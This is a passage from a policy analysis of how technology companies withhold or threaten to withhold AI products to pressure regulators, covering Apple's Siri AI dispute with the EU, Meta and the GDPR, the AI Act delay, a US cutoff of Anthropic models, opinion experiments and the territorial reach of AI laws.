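In June 2024 Apple said it would probably not release Apple Intelligence, its first set of AI features, in the EU that year. It blamed "regulatory uncertainties" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. 9to5Mac's *After Apple, Meta also withholding future AI models from EU countries* reports that the EU's competition regulator called this a "stunning open declaration" of anticompetitive behavior. American iPhones got the features in October 2024 and European ones in April 2025, after months of negotiation and with no change to the DMA.

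Apple then took its complaint to its customers in *The Digital Markets Act’s impacts on EU users* (2025), which lists features that Europeans were still missing, such as showing an iPhone's screen on a Mac, and tells them that their devices will "fall further behind". It also urges regulators to "take a closer look" at the law. The Commission was reviewing the DMA at the time, and Apple's formal response asked for the law to be repealed. This is a fairly clear attempt at the two-step route.

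The dispute grew in June 2026, when Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) announced that EU users would get it on Macs and Vision Pro headsets but not on iPhones or iPads. By Apple's account, the Commission wanted every rival assistant to have the same access as Siri AI from launch, which would let rivals read and send users' messages, make purchases and operate other apps. Apple warned that attackers can already hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

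Apple had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to give rival assistants access to the phone's functions. It proposed to launch Siri AI in Europe and phase in the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products", according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, which would have denied other assistants an equal chance, and compared the request to a driver asking a police officer to waive the speed limit.

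The two sides were probably describing the same plan. Apple's phase-in would have given Siri AI a head start of up to 18 months, which is what a law against favoring one's own products is supposed to prevent. Apple's security concern is also serious, since an assistant that can send messages and spend money is a valuable target. Apple says the rule itself creates the danger, whereas in most of the earlier cases the company wanted to relax a protection that the regulator was defending.

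Some observers doubt that the law was the real obstacle. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) calls Apple's explanation a pretext, because Apple could have launched a reduced version, as Google does with its Gemini assistant, and probably had not finished the product anyway. The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) cites a count by the Free Software Foundation Europe in which none of 56 formal requests for access under the DMA had led Apple to build anything new. Aymeric's *Siri AI* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Apple used the assistant's absence to pressure Brussels.

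Siri AI does work on European Macs, where the DMA's access rules do not apply. That supports Apple's claim that it withheld the feature from other devices because of the law, although a company that only wanted leverage might have done the same.

Holding back one feature costs much less than leaving a market. 9to5Mac puts Europe at roughly a quarter of Apple's global income. If a hypothetical phone maker sells $100 billion of products a year in Europe and a missing assistant puts off 1 percent of its buyers, withholding the assistant costs it $1 billion in sales, while leaving would cost all $100 billion. But if only 1 percent of buyers care enough to go elsewhere, there may also be few complaints to the EU.

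Apple had not won a change in the law by early December. In its three-year review of the DMA, the Commission concluded that the law was heading in the right direction and needed more enforcement (Markeviciute, 2026, *The EU’s Digital Markets Act*). In August the Commission published its own answers to questions about the dispute, which *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) contrasts with Apple's version.

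Apple has changed its tone since June, when it accused regulators of a "refusal to engage constructively". Tim Cook and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, then held a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). By October Apple was saying that it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*). Aymeric reports that European iPhones will get Siri AI in spring 2027 at the earliest. If it arrives then under the current DMA, this will be the second time Apple has held out for months and then complied.

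### Meta's multimodal models

In July 2024, a month after Apple's first announcement, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama model (one that could work with images as well as text) or later ones in the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

The law in question was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). Ireland's data protection regulator had recently asked Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. British regulators raised similar concerns but settled the matter much sooner. *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025) uses this contrast to argue that the obstacle to innovation was how national authorities in the EU interpreted the GDPR, sometimes in contradictory ways, rather than the GDPR itself.

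In September 2024 Meta also published an open letter with companies including Ericsson and Spotify, warning that Europe would miss out on open and multimodal models unless regulators gave quicker and more consistent answers about training data. Meta started training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, without any change to the GDPR's text, after the Irish regulator accepted extra safeguards.

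This case supports the view that withheld releases serve as a correction. A regulator that takes most of a year to answer a question imposes a delay that no legislature chose, and few people would have noticed this one if Meta had not held back a product. The remedy was a faster answer, since Meta did not need a weaker law to begin training.

Companies withhold products from parts of the United States as well as from Europe. Taylor Wessing reports that Meta also left Texas and Illinois out of a test that used facial recognition to verify people's identities. The firm links a separate delay by OpenAI in Europe to the AI Act.

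### How Europe postponed its high-risk rules

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as biometric identification and education, were due to start in August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws.

MacCarthy and Propp (2025), in *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*, report that the Commission justified delaying the rules on the grounds that companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, and the committee writing the standards had not finished. Under the proposal, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would start six months after the standards were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, would start 12 months after the standards were ready, and no later than 2 August 2028.

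European businesses had been asking for a delay for months. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, also called for a pause in the high-risk rules. He had warned in an earlier report for the EU that Europe was failing to build an innovative technology industry.

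Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to AI Central, a newsletter. The talks had nearly collapsed a week earlier over how to treat industrial AI, a dispute that drew in Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The final law set the later dates of December 2027 and August 2028, and entered into force six days before the original rules would have started.

The Commission called the package "simplification, not deregulation". That is largely fair for the high-risk rules, since MacCarthy and Propp found that the delay left the substantive requirements in place. But a duty that starts in December 2027 does not help a person whom a faulty hiring system rejects earlier that year. The delay also gives companies an incentive to slow down the European technical standards they help write, because they have now seen that unfinished standards can postpone a law.

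### What best explains the postponement

Withheld products were probably not the main reason the EU changed the AI Act, because it did not first change the laws that companies blamed for withholding them. Apple blamed the DMA, which the package left unchanged. Meta's trouble was with the GDPR, and the proposed changes to that law were still before the European Parliament in July 2026. GovAI could not find good evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model.

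The order in which legislators took up the rules is not conclusive, because only the high-risk rules had a deadline in August 2026 and had to be dealt with first. Better evidence is that the postponed duties mostly concern uses such as hiring software and medical devices, while the products missing from Europe were phone assistants and general-purpose models.

The withheld models probably had more influence on the data half of the package. The Commission proposed to let companies train AI on personal data if they have a "legitimate interest", which is more flexible than asking each person for consent. This is close to what Meta asked for in its letter. If Parliament passes the proposal and legislators cite models that Europeans could not get, Meta's case will look much more like a success for the two-step route. Legislators could use GovAI's figures to make that argument. The figures could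 not have influenced the May deal, because the report came out at the end of June, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

American pressure is a more plausible explanation. Abiri quotes Vice President Vance telling the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and describes the Trump administration pressing allies to deregulate. But MacCarthy and Propp point out that the Commission's package changed neither of the laws Washington was most likely to target, the DMA and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content. Within three weeks of proposing the package, the Commission also opened investigations involving Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google and fined the social network X €120 million.

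American influence cannot be ruled out, because a government under pressure might give way on one law to hold firm on others. The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks the Commission weakened a later plan to favor European technology because of pressure from Washington. Still, MacCarthy and Propp seem right that "home-grown fears" about competitiveness mattered more. European companies asked for the pause, Draghi endorsed it, and the late standards gave officials a practical reason to agree.

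Those fears were about Europe's own industry. Withholding an American model hurts Europeans who want to use it, but it may slightly help Mistral, which competes with it. Officials were worried about the success of American and Chinese companies in their home markets. In that broad sense, foreign results did help to change the rule, much as Lancieri and colleagues would predict, but those results didn't require any company to withhold anything.

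MacCarthy and Propp doubt that the changes will achieve their purpose. European technology companies also face a fragmented market, underdeveloped capital markets and harsh bankruptcy laws, and the omnibus fixes none of these.

### When Washington cut off access

In June 2026 Europe lost access to two of the world's most capable models because of a US order, not European law. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off worldwide because it could not check the nationality of everyone using them through shared cloud services.

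American officials issued the order after learning of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had unlocked one cybersecurity capability in one instance, and that this did not justify such a broad order. Britain asked for an exception and was told there was "zero chance" of one.

GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now limit European access to AI models more than regulation does, though someone who knew only that Fable 5 had disappeared from Europe could easily have blamed Brussels. Europe had struggled to get Mythos even before the order, because Anthropic was releasing it only to selected organizations. European law was a possible way to get access to it. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the Commission said in May it would use the AI Office's new enforcement powers if necessary.

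Many European politicians responded to the cutoff by calling for AI that no foreign government could switch off. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes French politicians who compared AI to electricity, and it also quotes a Finnish member of the European Parliament who warned against relying on access that can vanish overnight. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, responded by criticizing Britain's approach to regulation for putting safety ahead of building a competitive industry.

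Even if British rules did not cause the loss, Tugendhat could reasonably argue that a country with its own leading AI company would have been less exposed. But that company would need computing power, money and energy as well as lighter rules, and Nolan reports that Europe is short of the first three. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, questioned whether Europe should join an all-out race if its models are only a few percentage points behind, and suggested smaller, more efficient models.

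The order also exposes a weakness in the two-step route for AI, since the supposedly permissive country pulled the product from everyone without notice.

### Threats to leave

A company can also threaten to leave, which takes even less than withholding a release because there is no foreign product for anyone to examine. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which legislators were still negotiating. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. It stayed and in 2025 signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

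OpenAI made a similar argument in California. In an August 2024 letter, it warned the sponsor of SB 1047, a strict safety bill that the governor later vetoed, that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. But SB 1047 would also have covered developers based elsewhere if they did business in California, so a company that moved to Texas would still have had to give up its Californian customers to escape the law.

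By March 2025 OpenAI was emphasizing competition with China. In a submission to the federal government, which Abiri cites, it warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It asked for relief from state AI bills and proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with federal agencies. This argument doesn't depend on any company leaving California, and past behavior can't disprove it. Altman's 2023 warning was easier to check, and OpenAI did not follow through on it.

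Warnings that a rule will drive companies away are sometimes credible. Researchers and investors do move, and a state could lose new companies even if no established company announces that it is leaving. Legislators who hear this warning can ask which duty would make a company leave and whether moving would free it from that duty.

### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors have also tried to change who writes the rules. Leading the Future, a campaign group that follows Fairshake's model, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It favors a single national AI policy over separate state laws. Meta created its own groups for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

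Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, judged that the industry's groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterms and the pro-safety groups did well. It did not think AI had decided many votes, apart from some local races and ballot measures, so the results are weak evidence of what voters want from AI law. They are better evidence that money alone could not repeat Fairshake's 2024 success. One possible reason is that few voters had strong views about crypto, while candidates of both parties campaigned on AI's effects on jobs, electricity bills and children.

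The industry may now find it harder to get a federal law that overrides state AI rules but imposes no strict duties itself. According to Transformer, the election made strong AI legislation much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

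## Surveys and experiments on whether foreign examples change opinion

The two-step route depends on people at home changing their view of a rule once they learn what happens without it elsewhere. Researchers can test this with a survey experiment, in which they show randomly chosen groups different information and then ask everyone the same questions. A large difference in the answers probably comes from the information. The most relevant experiments cover social policy, bike lanes and trade rather than AI products, but they give a rough idea of how far a foreign example can move opinion.

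### When other governments have already acted

*Diffusion through Democracy* (Linos, 2011) found that American voters changed their positions on family policy substantially when they learned what other countries had chosen or what the United Nations recommended. Katerina Linos, a law professor at Berkeley, also covered health insurance in a 2013 book.

Her experiments used representative samples of Americans. One group said whether it supported a policy, either paid maternity leave or universal health insurance. Other groups first learned that Canada had adopted the policy, that most Western countries had, that the UN recommended it or that American experts did. According to a review by Aydin (2015), one version of the question began with the statement that "most other Western governments provide health insurance".

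The law professor Ryan Goodman (2013) reports in *Linos Book Symposium* that telling people most Western countries had maternity leave raised support for it by 30 percent among those who said they knew little about the subject and by 16 percent among those who said they knew a lot. Support rose even when people were told that taxes would go up. Republicans responded more than Democrats.

Linos thinks foreign examples reassure voters that a proposal is mainstream and not a radical experiment. Goodman suspects that many people just like to conform. He points out that well-informed people also changed their minds, and that on health insurance they did so about as much as everyone else. Linos (2013), in *Linos Book Symposium*, replies that Americans were debating health insurance so intensely at the time that most already knew a lot about it. She accepts that both explanations may be right and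 that her experiments cannot distinguish between them.

Either explanation is unfavorable to a company with only one permissive host country. Próspera's clinics cannot claim that most Western countries allow their treatments. Tesla was in a better position by late 2026, when it could name 12 European countries that had accepted its driving system. The policies Linos studied also gave people a new benefit, while the two-step route usually requires them to give up a protection, which they may be less willing to do.

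Linos also found that governments were disproportionately likely to copy countries that their citizens read about in the news. According to Aydin, politicians mostly cite large, rich and culturally close countries, even when others have had better results. Evidence of success did help health reforms spread, but it mattered less for family policy. The preference for familiar countries should help AI companies in Europe, because their products usually appear first in the United States, which Europeans hear about often.

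Politicians may cite a foreign country without being influenced by it. Zaring (2013), in *Linos Book Symposium*, objects that members of Congress can discuss France in a health debate and then vote for a bill because someone promised them a road project.

### Stories of success

Linos told people what other governments had done, but not how well it had worked. In *Learning about successfully implemented sustainability policies abroad increases support for sustainable domestic policies*, Mackin, Spelman and Waytz (2024) came closer to the two-step route by giving Americans articles about foreign successes. Across four experiments with 2,524 participants in total, some read about Paris or Bogotá making room for cyclists and pedestrians, or about wind power in Denmark. In the first three experiments, the control groups read about ordinary American streets or energy. Everyone then rated their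 support for similar policies at home on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Foreign example | Average support in the control group | Average support after reading about the example |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, first experiment | 4.74 | 5.48 |
| Denmark | 5.32 | 5.73 |
| Paris, third experiment | 4.99 | 5.43 |
| Bogotá | 4.99 | 5.42 |
| Paris, with Chicago residents asked about a local highway | 5.20 | 5.79 |

The largest of these effects, in the first experiment, was half a standard deviation. This means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about Paris would be more supportive about 64 percent of the time.

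The example of Bogotá was as persuasive as that of Paris, so a host does not have to be rich to persuade people who hear about it. Linos's findings suggest, however, that people are less likely to hear about a host that is not rich.

The articles had less effect on what people did than on their survey answers. In the Danish experiment, participants divided a dollar between a wind-energy group and a fossil-fuel group. Those who had read about Denmark gave the wind group an average of 81 cents, compared with 75 cents in the control group. In the Paris and Bogotá experiment, a similar test with a cycling charity found no clear difference, and several other measures in Chicago also showed none. A company that needs people to write to their legislators cannot assume they will do so just because their survey answers change.

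Mackin and colleagues did not compare a foreign success with an equally impressive American one, so some of the effect may come from reading about any success. Participants were also already fairly favorable to these policies before reading the articles, which did not have to overcome a fear of serious harm.

Other research suggests smaller effects. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies* (Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues, 2020) combined 36 experiments in which people learned whether a policy worked. Evidence that it worked raised support by the equivalent of a move from 50 to 54 percent, while evidence that it did not lowered support by the equivalent of a move from 50 to 44 percent. Most of the experiments had a high risk of bias, and the difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance.

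A change of four points could decide a close referendum, but only if everyone saw the evidence. If a quarter of voters read a story that shifts their opinion by four points, opinion across the whole electorate shifts by only one point. Opponents who can document failures abroad may persuade at least as many people as the company does, which gives the company a reason to keep its bad results private.

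### Examples that backfire

In *What Do Voters Learn from Foreign News?*, Chiang, Kuo and colleagues (2020) ran the same experiment in Japan and Taiwan. They showed randomly chosen people news reports about a trade agreement between South Korea and China, then asked whether their own government should sign one with China. The news reduced opposition by 6 percentage points in Taiwan but increased it by about 8 points in Japan.

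Chiang and colleagues attribute the difference largely to whether people saw South Korea as a peer of their own country. If they had combined equal numbers of people from the two places, they would have found an average change of about one point and might have concluded that foreign news hardly matters.

Europeans could divide in a similar way over American AI. Those who see the United States as a peer may want the products Americans have. Others may treat the American experience as a reason to keep Europe's rules, especially after Washington cut off access to two leading models in June 2026.

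Foreign examples can also put people off a policy. The economist Marcella Alsan and colleagues told some of their 8,206 respondents in five Western democracies how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain COVID-19. Those respondents became less willing to give up their own rights. The information was negative, so this is less surprising than the Japanese result, where neutral-sounding trade news increased opposition.

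### Good news about AI

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested how good and bad news about AI itself affected 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. In each of these groups, half the texts cited a scientist and half cited a news article. A control group read nothing.

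Participants then rated several statements from -100 to 100. The good news added 20.5 points to their belief that AI would help the environment, and the bad news subtracted 29.4.

Their views on regulation changed much less. The control group's average support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies was 41.7. Bad news raised it by 5.4 points, and good news lowered it by 4.2. The paper's abstract says that positive messages lowered support for regulation. But the combined result for good news is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.069), even on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass.

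The version that cited a news article did pass, with a drop of 6 points. This is weak evidence that journalists are more persuasive than scientists, because Brodeur and colleagues found that the choice of messenger significantly affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, a preference for AI-enabled fridges.

Even if the 4-point drop is real, average support would still be about 37, well on the side of stricter regulation. People can think a technology is useful and still want rules for the companies that make it.

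The good news in these texts was a forecast about American buildings in 2050, whereas news of a deployment abroad would describe a real product that Americans were missing and a country with lighter rules. Brodeur and colleagues also asked about environmental regulation, and someone who wants AI companies to use less electricity may have no view on whether they should test their models for dangerous abilities. A real product that people could see foreigners using might be more persuasive than a forecast, but the experiment cannot show that.

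### Safety rules and the race with China

American politicians already argue against AI rules by citing a foreign rival's progress, though not a particular foreign product. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

Most voters seem unconvinced that protecting America's lead over China justifies looser AI rules. On 3–7 April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and protecting that lead. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean giving up the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less keen than other voters, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it. In March 2025, the firm had asked 2,299 voters about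 stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive globally, and a majority chose the rules then too.

The downside is explicit in a question like this, but the rule is vague. A voter can support "stricter rules" without knowing which product they would delay, and might answer differently about a rule that kept a useful assistant off her phone.

For *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026 how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI. It did not ask them to weigh the race against safety. Forty-three percent said extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important and 22 percent not too or not at all important. Fifty-four percent of Republicans chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34 percent of Democrats.

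Pew also found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI than the United States, 12 percent thought the reverse, and a third were not sure. If so many people already believe China is ahead and most voters still want stricter rules, further reports of Chinese success may not change many minds.

*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), Semafor's report on another poll, points the same way but deserves more caution. The poll was commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes actors, musicians and writers, whose members have a direct interest in copyright protection, one of the policies the poll found popular. The poll also found that more people support guardrails than think it is important to lead China in technology, but this finding is weaker than it sounds because many people may want both.

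People outside the United States also support AI regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. People who knew more about AI were more supportive. But the statement is so broad that nearly anyone can agree with it, including people who would oppose every existing rule.

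*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a GovAI experiment, published in 2019, that directly tested arguments about the AI race. An article urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China had little effect. An article warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war reduced agreement with more investment in military AI by 27 percent. None of the articles changed views much on cooperating with China, which could include common safety standards. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

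### Why rules can change without a majority

Most of these experiments measured opinions minutes after people read a single text. Mackin and colleagues did not test whether the effects they found lasted, though they cite earlier research in which brief messages changed energy use for weeks. A campaign to change a law can take years, and its opponents will tell their own stories throughout.

General surveys also largely miss the small groups that do most of the campaigning. A survey of 2,000 people would most likely include nobody with mitochondrial disease. It would include few of the special-forces veterans who campaigned for ibogaine, and those few would have almost no effect on the average.

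The experiments did not test officials either. In several cases, officials changed a rule without any sign that most voters had asked them to. Veterans and a podcaster helped persuade President Trump to sign the ibogaine order, and the CFTC had only one sitting member when it approved perpetual futures. In Austin, a majority voted for the fingerprint rule, but the Texas legislature removed it.

A legislator may gain votes by siding with a minority. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 voters, 600 want to keep a rule and 400 want to repeal it. Only 1 percent of the rule's supporters would change their vote over the issue, but 5 percent of its opponents would. A legislator who votes for repeal would therefore lose 6 votes and gain 20.

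Linos's theory that politicians follow voters' views on foreign examples therefore fits health insurance or maternity leave, which affect millions of families, better than a technical rule that few people have heard of. AI safety may be becoming more like health insurance in this respect. The Human Artistry Campaign calls AI "a vote-moving issue", but the campaign benefits if politicians believe that, and Transformer judged that AI decided few votes in the November 2026 midterms. For now, a legislator who weakens an AI rule that most voters like may lose few votes, unless someone organizes the people who want to keep the rule.

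## Which AI rules reach systems built or run abroad

Before a company can use results from abroad to change a rule at home, it has to launch somewhere the rule does not apply. A clinic can do that by opening across the border. It is harder to say where an AI model is, because a company can train it in one country and run it in another for customers in a third.

Lawmakers can give a rule extraterritorial scope, meaning it covers conduct or companies outside their territory. This could block the two-step route at its first step, offshore deployment, but it would also let one country restrict what people in another may use. The best justification is that harm from AI may spread beyond the host country.

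### How a model differs from a clinic

People can use a model on a foreign server without leaving home, as Americans did with Polymarket. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, anyone can copy them and run the model independently. Neither the company nor the host can then recall those copies.

Most of Próspera's gene-therapy patients are foreigners, so the place that hosts a clinic does not bear all the harm either. Unlike those patients, who chose their treatment, the victims of a cyberattack did not choose the model that helped the attacker. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, imagines a firm that uses an unrestricted model to try to swing an election in a neighboring country. A Bermuda holding company runs the model in a Brazilian data center, using an algorithm it licenses from an Irish firm, and sends the profits to Guernsey, so none of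 those four places has to bear the consequences of the election.

Suppose, with invented figures, that hosting an AI company brings $50 million a year to a country of 8 million people, and that the company's model causes an expected $10 billion of harm a year, spread evenly over the world's roughly 8 billion people. The host bears only $10 million of that harm, so it gains a net $40 million a year while everyone else loses nearly $10 billion.

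*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper published by the legal research institute LawAI, compares the benefits of international rules in nine policy areas. It considers cross-border harm, regulatory arbitrage, differences in countries' ability to regulate, and the need for compatible rules. It finds strong benefits for testing models and monitoring incidents, but lower or mixed benefits for data privacy and bias.

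### What can trigger a duty

Suppose a company starts training a model in its home country in January 2027, and its engineers begin using the model in their work in April. The company releases it in a country with permissive AI rules in July 2027 and starts selling it at home in July 2028. A safety duty could begin on any of these dates, depending on what triggers it.

| Trigger | When the duty starts | How the company could avoid it |
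|---|---|---|
| The company has its base at home | January 2027 or earlier | Move its headquarters |
| It trains the model at home | January 2027 | Train in a foreign data center |
| Its staff use the model at home | April 2027 | Limit early use to foreign offices |
| People at home use the model's output | July 2027 at the earliest | Block users at home and forbid customers to send results there |
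| It sells the model at home | July 2028 | Stay out of the home market |

If a duty starts only with sales at home, the company can operate abroad for a year before it has to comply. That delay may be acceptable for an app that diagnoses skin infections, because its mistakes mostly hurt its own users and the host country can make its own rules to protect them. The delay is too long for a model that could help criminals attack hospitals in other countries, because that danger starts with the foreign release, or earlier if someone steals the weights.

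The earlier triggers also have drawbacks. A duty on domestic training gives companies a reason to build data centers abroad, and a duty on domestic companies does not apply to their foreign competitors. A rule about output can cover both offshore training and foreign companies, but officials may never learn that a manager's report came from a model abroad.

Companies can also avoid a rule by stopping just short of the event that triggers it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, another LawAI paper, gives an example from the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union planned missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a full orbit, which did not count as being in orbit. An AI company might similarly describe a foreign launch as a test.

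### What the EU's law covers

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that company is based. It also covers organizations in the EU that use AI systems in their work, and foreign companies whose AI systems produce output used in the EU.

The output rule is meant to stop firms from avoiding the EU's AI Act by running AI systems abroad. Recital 22, part of the act's explanatory introduction, describes a European firm that hires a foreign contractor to run a high-risk system and send back the results. For example, a Spanish employer could send job applications abroad and receive a ranked list of candidates without the AI system entering the EU.

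Under the recital, the output must be "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2 requires only that someone uses it there. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) calls this difference slight but material. If a Brazilian firm writes a report with AI for a client in São Paulo, and the client forwards it to Paris, Article 2 could cover the firm even though it never intended the report for use in the EU. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so the broader reading is a real possibility.

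The output rule applies to AI systems but does not mention general-purpose models, so the strictest duties for model developers, in Article 55, seem to start only when a developer puts its model on the EU market. If the invented company were based in the EU, it could train its model there and launch it abroad without triggering those duties, and it could wait until July 2028.

Using the model internally might start the duties sooner. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Another recital treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. On that reading, the duties would start in April 2027, when the engineers begin using the model. The act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market or enters service, but nobody has tested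 where that exemption ends.

The act also leaves a gap for models that third parties bring into Europe. It has rules for importers and distributors of AI systems, but the law firm Freshfields notes that these roles do not apply to general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, did not change the conditions that determine where the act applies.

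### What California and New York cover

California's SB 53 could apply much earlier. The text archived by AGORA has no clause limiting where the law applies. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, and the law does not restrict where that third party is. If the invented company were based in California, and the company and its model were large enough to be covered, the company would appear to owe a public transparency report by July 2027, when it launches abroad.

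Giving the weights to a foreign partner would also count as deployment, which includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. The company could not avoid the heavier duties by using a small subsidiary, because the $500 million revenue test includes affiliates. An exception covers access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, but the company would find it hard to defend using that exception for a foreign launch with 200,000 paying customers.

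SB 53 may not apply worldwide even though it states no territorial limit, because American courts often presume that a state law does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly said so. The case for exemption would be strong for a Chinese developer with no business in California but weak for a company that planned its foreign launch from an office in San Francisco.

The text of New York's RAISE Act published by the State Senate applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in the state. If the invented company trained its model in New York, the act would cover the model from January 2027, and the company would have to file its disclosure statement before training began. If it trained the model in Texas and had no other activity in New York, the act probably would not apply until sales started there in July 2028.

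It is less clear what would happen if New Yorkers used the foreign service over the internet during the year in between. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act lets the state's new AI office make rules, so the office might be able to clarify this.

Both state laws also cover internal use, but only by large developers. These developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so officials could learn something about the invented company's model before it goes abroad. This matters because, as Kwon and Casper explain, the versions companies use internally often have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's computers.

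Officials may not learn much from the summaries. Kwon and Casper point out that developers do not have to include the underlying test data, and that neither state has a way to check what developers write. Both laws also require developers to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". New York requires large developers to register, while California has to work out for itself which companies its law covers.

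### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that safety laws apply to a company based on its size and activities rather than on a particular model. The test might be the company's annual spending on AI research or computing power. The company's duties would cover its work as a whole, including how it protects technical secrets and guards against employees who might sabotage safety systems.

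They make this argument mainly because the technology changes faster than legal definitions. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many larger ones at math and coding. Its training almost certainly used too little computing power for it to be covered by SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Models of this kind do better when they use more computing power on each answer, and a training threshold does not count that power.

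*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that normally requires 10^26 operations of training but might need only 10^24 if the model uses more computation when answering. The lower figure is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American ones.

A duty on the developer would also apply when the developer works abroad, as American bribery law already does. An American company that bribes a foreign official commits a crime at home even if the host country tolerates bribes. Under such a duty, the invented company would have the same safety obligations in July 2027 as in July 2028.

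The company could still move its headquarters or sell the model to an independent foreign firm, and the law would not apply to a competitor that had always been foreign. The risk of an American company leaving without officials noticing is small for now, because only five to ten are at the frontier by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count.

### Certifying countries

Governments could put pressure on host countries instead of applying their own rules to companies abroad. Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an international organization that would certify countries whose AI oversight meets minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods from uncertified countries if AI was used to produce them. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips and other inputs AI developers need.

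In the earlier example, the host gained $40 million a year by accepting the company. If losing its certification cost the host $100 million in exports, it would do better to adopt the standards or turn the company away. International bodies already use similar pressure in aviation and in the fight against money laundering.

The import ban would be hard to administer because so many businesses use AI, and customs officers cannot tell, for example, whether a chatbot helped design a shoe. The ban would also work better against a small country than a large one. If the United States refused certification, other countries would have to choose between weakening the ban and giving up much of their trade with the largest producer of advanced AI. The proposal therefore depends on the main AI powers agreeing on the standards first, or at least not opposing them.

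### Controlling the computers that run models

A government could also regulate the cloud companies whose computers run AI models. It might require them to check who their customers are, keep records or cut off dangerous uses. Ansari assessed 20 such controls and found that commercial technology already exists to support 15 of them. The ratings depend partly on judgment. A second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

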